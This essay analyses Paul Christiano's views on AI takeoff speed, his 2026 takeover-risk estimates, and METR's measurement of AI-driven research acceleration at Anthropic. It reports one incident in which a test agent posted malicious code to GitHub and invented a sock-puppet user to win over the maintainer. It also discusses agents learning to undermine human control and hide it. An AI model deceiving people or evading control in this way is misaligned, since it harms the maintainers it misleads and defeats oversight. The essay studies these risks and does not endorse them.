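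The measure itself can also miss large differences in how powerful AI is. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The basket then costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys just under twice as much. The second AI is far more powerful, but neither one doubles output by this measure.

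Christiano accepted that the answer might depend on the measure. He thought it fairly likely that some ways of valuing output would show a fast takeoff and others a continuous one, depending mostly on how much weight they gave to AI research. He suggested imagining alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its long-run worth, and thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that measure. The aliens' measure may be closer to what he meant in 2018, but he had chosen world output so that people could check the prediction, and nobody can check a valuation based on long-run worth.

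### The state of the criterion

World output has not doubled over any recent four-year period, so it has not yet met the GDP-doubling criterion. It has not failed the criterion either, since that can happen only when output doubles within a single year. Smooth progress on benchmarks does not show whether the criterion will be met, because a takeoff can be both smooth and short. If superintelligence needs only about three times as much computing power as the first AI that could transform the world, developers might get from one to the other in a year, with no jump in progress and no time for the economy to react.

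"Takeoff speeds" defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling. The time available for that four-year doubling is already a constraint. If output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2026, the growth required after that depends on when the first one-year doubling begins.

| First one-year doubling begins at the end of | Average yearly growth needed from 2027 until then |
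|---|---|
| 2027 | 83% |
| 2028 | 37% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2030 | 19% |

Kokotajlo has long argued that Christiano's kind of takeoff is hard to reconcile with an early date for powerful AI, because weaker systems would have too little time to double the economy. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Christiano's earlier answer was that people mainly found a continuous takeoff hard to imagine if they expected transformative AI in the 2020s, and he thought the 2030s more likely. But in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said in November 2026 that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

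Another LessWrong commenter was willing to bet at 2:1 that the central predictions of "Takeoff speeds" would prove false, which implies a confidence of about two-thirds. The commenter was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but thought AI systems were growing much faster than the economic value they produced, and expected automated AI research to widen the gap. Christiano himself was at 40–50%, so the two were not very far apart on the criterion.

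Christiano's criterion could also classify a fast takeoff as slow. Superintelligence might arrive while world output was still growing by 3% a year, and then need several years to build factories and power stations. If annual growth then rose through 20%, 40% and 70% before reaching 100%, output would meet the criterion for a slow takeoff, even though no weaker AI had transformed the economy first.

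## AI that speeds up AI research: Christiano in government and in 2026

In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of the most capable models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. Such testing is most useful if takeoff is continuous. By autumn 2026 he had left the government and was running the Alignment Research Center again. He had also become much more worried about the near future.

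### The September statement

On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he would serve on the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as his subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model behind them. They imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two is about 11%, so he expected the yearly risk to grow.

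OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take "anywhere from several months to several years" and called his forecast extremely uncertain. He argued that after full automation, better algorithms would directly provide more and better automated researchers, who would look for even better algorithms. He thought the evidence was weak but suggested that this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the entire period since the transformer, and he believed the result would be superintelligence.

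The transformer dates from June 2017, so he was describing more than nine years of progress in six months, over 18 times the average speed of that period. This fits what he told Yudkowsky in 2021, provided that full automation comes about 18 months after AI catches up with human researchers. In his 2021 sketch, AI that had caught up took a year to double its impact, then six months, then three. If the doubling time keeps halving, the whole series takes two years. The first two doublings take 18 months, and all the rest fall within the last six.

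He also gave a reason for expecting the explosion to go badly. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, so an agent might learn to undermine human control and hide that it did so if that earns more reward. Christiano thought recent incidents showed that the danger was more than theoretical. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example he later gave in a lecture. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then invented another user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

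### The November warnings

Christiano gave that lecture in Toronto, as one of three on consecutive evenings from 9 November in a series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He said a takeover in that period is "something like a coin flip" if companies continue to develop AI as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if they did.

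He repeated the warning, speaking as a private citizen, in the interview that Patel published on 16 November. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year comes from the same interview. If the explosion takes six months, superintelligence within a year would require developers to fully automate AI research in about six months, which is near the short end of his September range.

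It is hard to tell how much his estimates had changed since September. His one-year estimate may hardly have changed, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms (10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%). His three-year estimate probably rose, even though the coin flip assumes full speed and the earlier 15% allows for a slowdown. If the risk were 50% at full speed and 5% with a slowdown, an overall risk of 15% would require a 78% chance of a slowdown, and he would hardly call 5% exceptionally high.

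Christiano attributed his alarm mainly to developments in the field over the previous three to six months. He said in Toronto that people had seen roughly what they might expect to see shortly before something really bad. In the interview, he said his main worry for the very short term was the automation of AI development, which could rapidly increase the quality and quantity of the labour going into AI research. He thought it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government was three, six or twelve months away.

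Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as generally very happy with much of his history of AI predictions. His dates are the weak part. In 2023 he gave 15% by 2030, and in 2026 he gave 30% for a single year, on the condition that nobody slows down. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

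Christiano seems to have changed his mind about the danger of the feedback loop as well as about timing. In 2022 he expected faster safety research to keep the loop from quickly becoming lethal. In 2026 he thought it "quite likely" that humans would lose control at some point during a rapid explosion. He still hoped that AI systems would solve the alignment problem during the explosion, but he didn't think any single current approach had a better than even chance of working.

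### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a few days before the lectures. It is the most detailed outside evidence on whether the feedback loop has started. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

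Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

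METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI was adding about 0.8 to what would otherwise have been 1.2. That would put Anthropic fairly close to the crossover in Christiano's 2021 account, where AI contributes as much as human researchers do. On his old timetable, the explosion would then end roughly two years later, around the end of 2028. This calculation is crude, because contributions to progress are hard to separate, but it shows that his 2026 warnings do not require a new theory of takeoff.

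Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the models, and METR was unsure how well the benchmarks track broader real-world ability. However, the result seems to have surprised METR's staff. Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

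AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust.

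Anthropic had its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

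### One jump or a faster pace

Sceptics can read the same data as a single jump. Anthropic's public models can be made to fit the explanation that its Mythos model was unusually good and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. One year of data can hardly distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in pace. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on some scale. A one-time jump of 10 points and a permanent doubling of the pace would both produce a gain of 20 points in the first year. The results would differ only in the second year, when models would gain 10 points after a one-time jump and 20 if the pace had doubled.

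Mowshowitz accepts that the public models allow this reading but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. His reply is reasonable, though a few more models from the same company and year are a weak test. The disagreement matters for Christiano's view as well as for the date of superintelligence. If research automation raised the pace, progress sped up through the mechanism he described in 2021. A jump from one model would be less reason for alarm about 2027, but it would fit Yudkowsky's expectations about as well as Christiano's.

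In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, wrote that METR's assessment had made him think full automation of AI research was much more likely to come soon. AI was already better at research than he had realised, and it was improving faster. He thought an intelligence explosion after that was only moderately more likely than before. Full automation could arrive next year but produce a large, limited speed-up, whereas an explosion requires the feedback loop to keep accelerating even when computing power is fixed.

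He breaks the loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop's strength depends on all three. For example, suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research labour available, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last.

| Effect of doubling labour | Effort multiplies by | Each doubling of ability takes | Result |
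|---|---|---|---|
| Effort rises in full proportion | 2 | 0.75 times as long as the last | Progress accelerates |
| Shortage of computing power limits the gain | 1.41 | 1.06 times as long as the last | Progress slows |

In the first case, if the first doubling takes four months, the whole series takes 16 months. In the second, researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so even unlimited automated labour does not cause an explosion. Christiano's 2021 sketch, in which that factor is 0.5, is more optimistic about the loop than either row. Under these assumptions about labour, a factor of 0.5 would require that research does not get harder at all.

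Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first step most. They also count against the view of economists who believe a shortage of computing power would keep extra labour from helping much, because extra labour already seems to have helped a great deal. But the shortage could begin to matter later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers cannot find them without larger training runs.

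He also answers people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If extra AI labour did not produce the faster progress, the same research effort was yielding more, so the third step must be stronger than expected. He gives reinforcement learning as an example of a method that made progress easier. He is right about the past year, but a method that works very well once may not have an equally good successor, so it gives less reason to expect an explosion than a lasting increase in labour would.

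Davidson concludes that the question is still open and that an explosion is "far from inevitable". Cotra's simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. In the debate Patel hosted in November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Christiano's one-in-three estimate lies between these positions and seems to express about as much confidence as the public evidence can support.

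### Whether a rapid explosion fits a continuous takeoff

An explosion lasting months does not require a jump in ability, and Christiano already gave months a real chance in 2022. In 2021 he asked why even an AI civilisation cut off from humans would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal. METR's findings are what he would have hoped to see, because research sped up noticeably while AI still needed people for the most important work, and outsiders could measure the change before full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise argues that self-improvement has no single starting moment, although he expects a recognisable point after which it is clearly under way.

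But these findings do not refute Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. A pile that cannot sustain a reaction still multiplies neutrons from an outside source. If each fission causes k new ones on average, every neutron from the source leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.5 doubles the source, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If human research is the source, the speed-up at Anthropic corresponds very roughly to a k of 0.5. AI would then be halfway to a self-sustaining explosion, and how much more warning people get would depend on how quickly k rises to 1. Unlike the early piles, though, AI is already very useful to the people who build it.

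The other half of the argument in "Takeoff speeds" is that weaker AI would have transformed the world before an explosion. An explosion in 2027 would conflict with that, because it would begin in an economy whose growth AI has hardly affected.

His 2026 account helps explain how this could happen. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling or competing with it. Such a system would not need predecessors working throughout the economy. AI companies already have internal models stronger than the ones they sell, and they can use them for research first. The 2018 investment argument does not rule this out. Investors did see powerful AI coming and spent enormous sums on it, but the best use of an early research system may be to build a better one.

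So the date of the explosion matters more than its length. If full automation takes until the mid-2030s, ordinary businesses will have a decade to adopt weaker AI, and a four-year doubling of world output could come before the explosion, even a very short one. If full automation is only several months away, there is almost no time for either, even if progress inside the laboratories is smooth. Christiano saw "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth" if superintelligence comes that soon.

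Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology during the explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down safely. A pause would give weaker AI more time to spread through the economy, which would make the takeoff more continuous. But in 2021 he warned about people holding AI back from AI research and later relenting. By that reasoning, a pause could make the eventual explosion more abrupt unless developers restart gradually.
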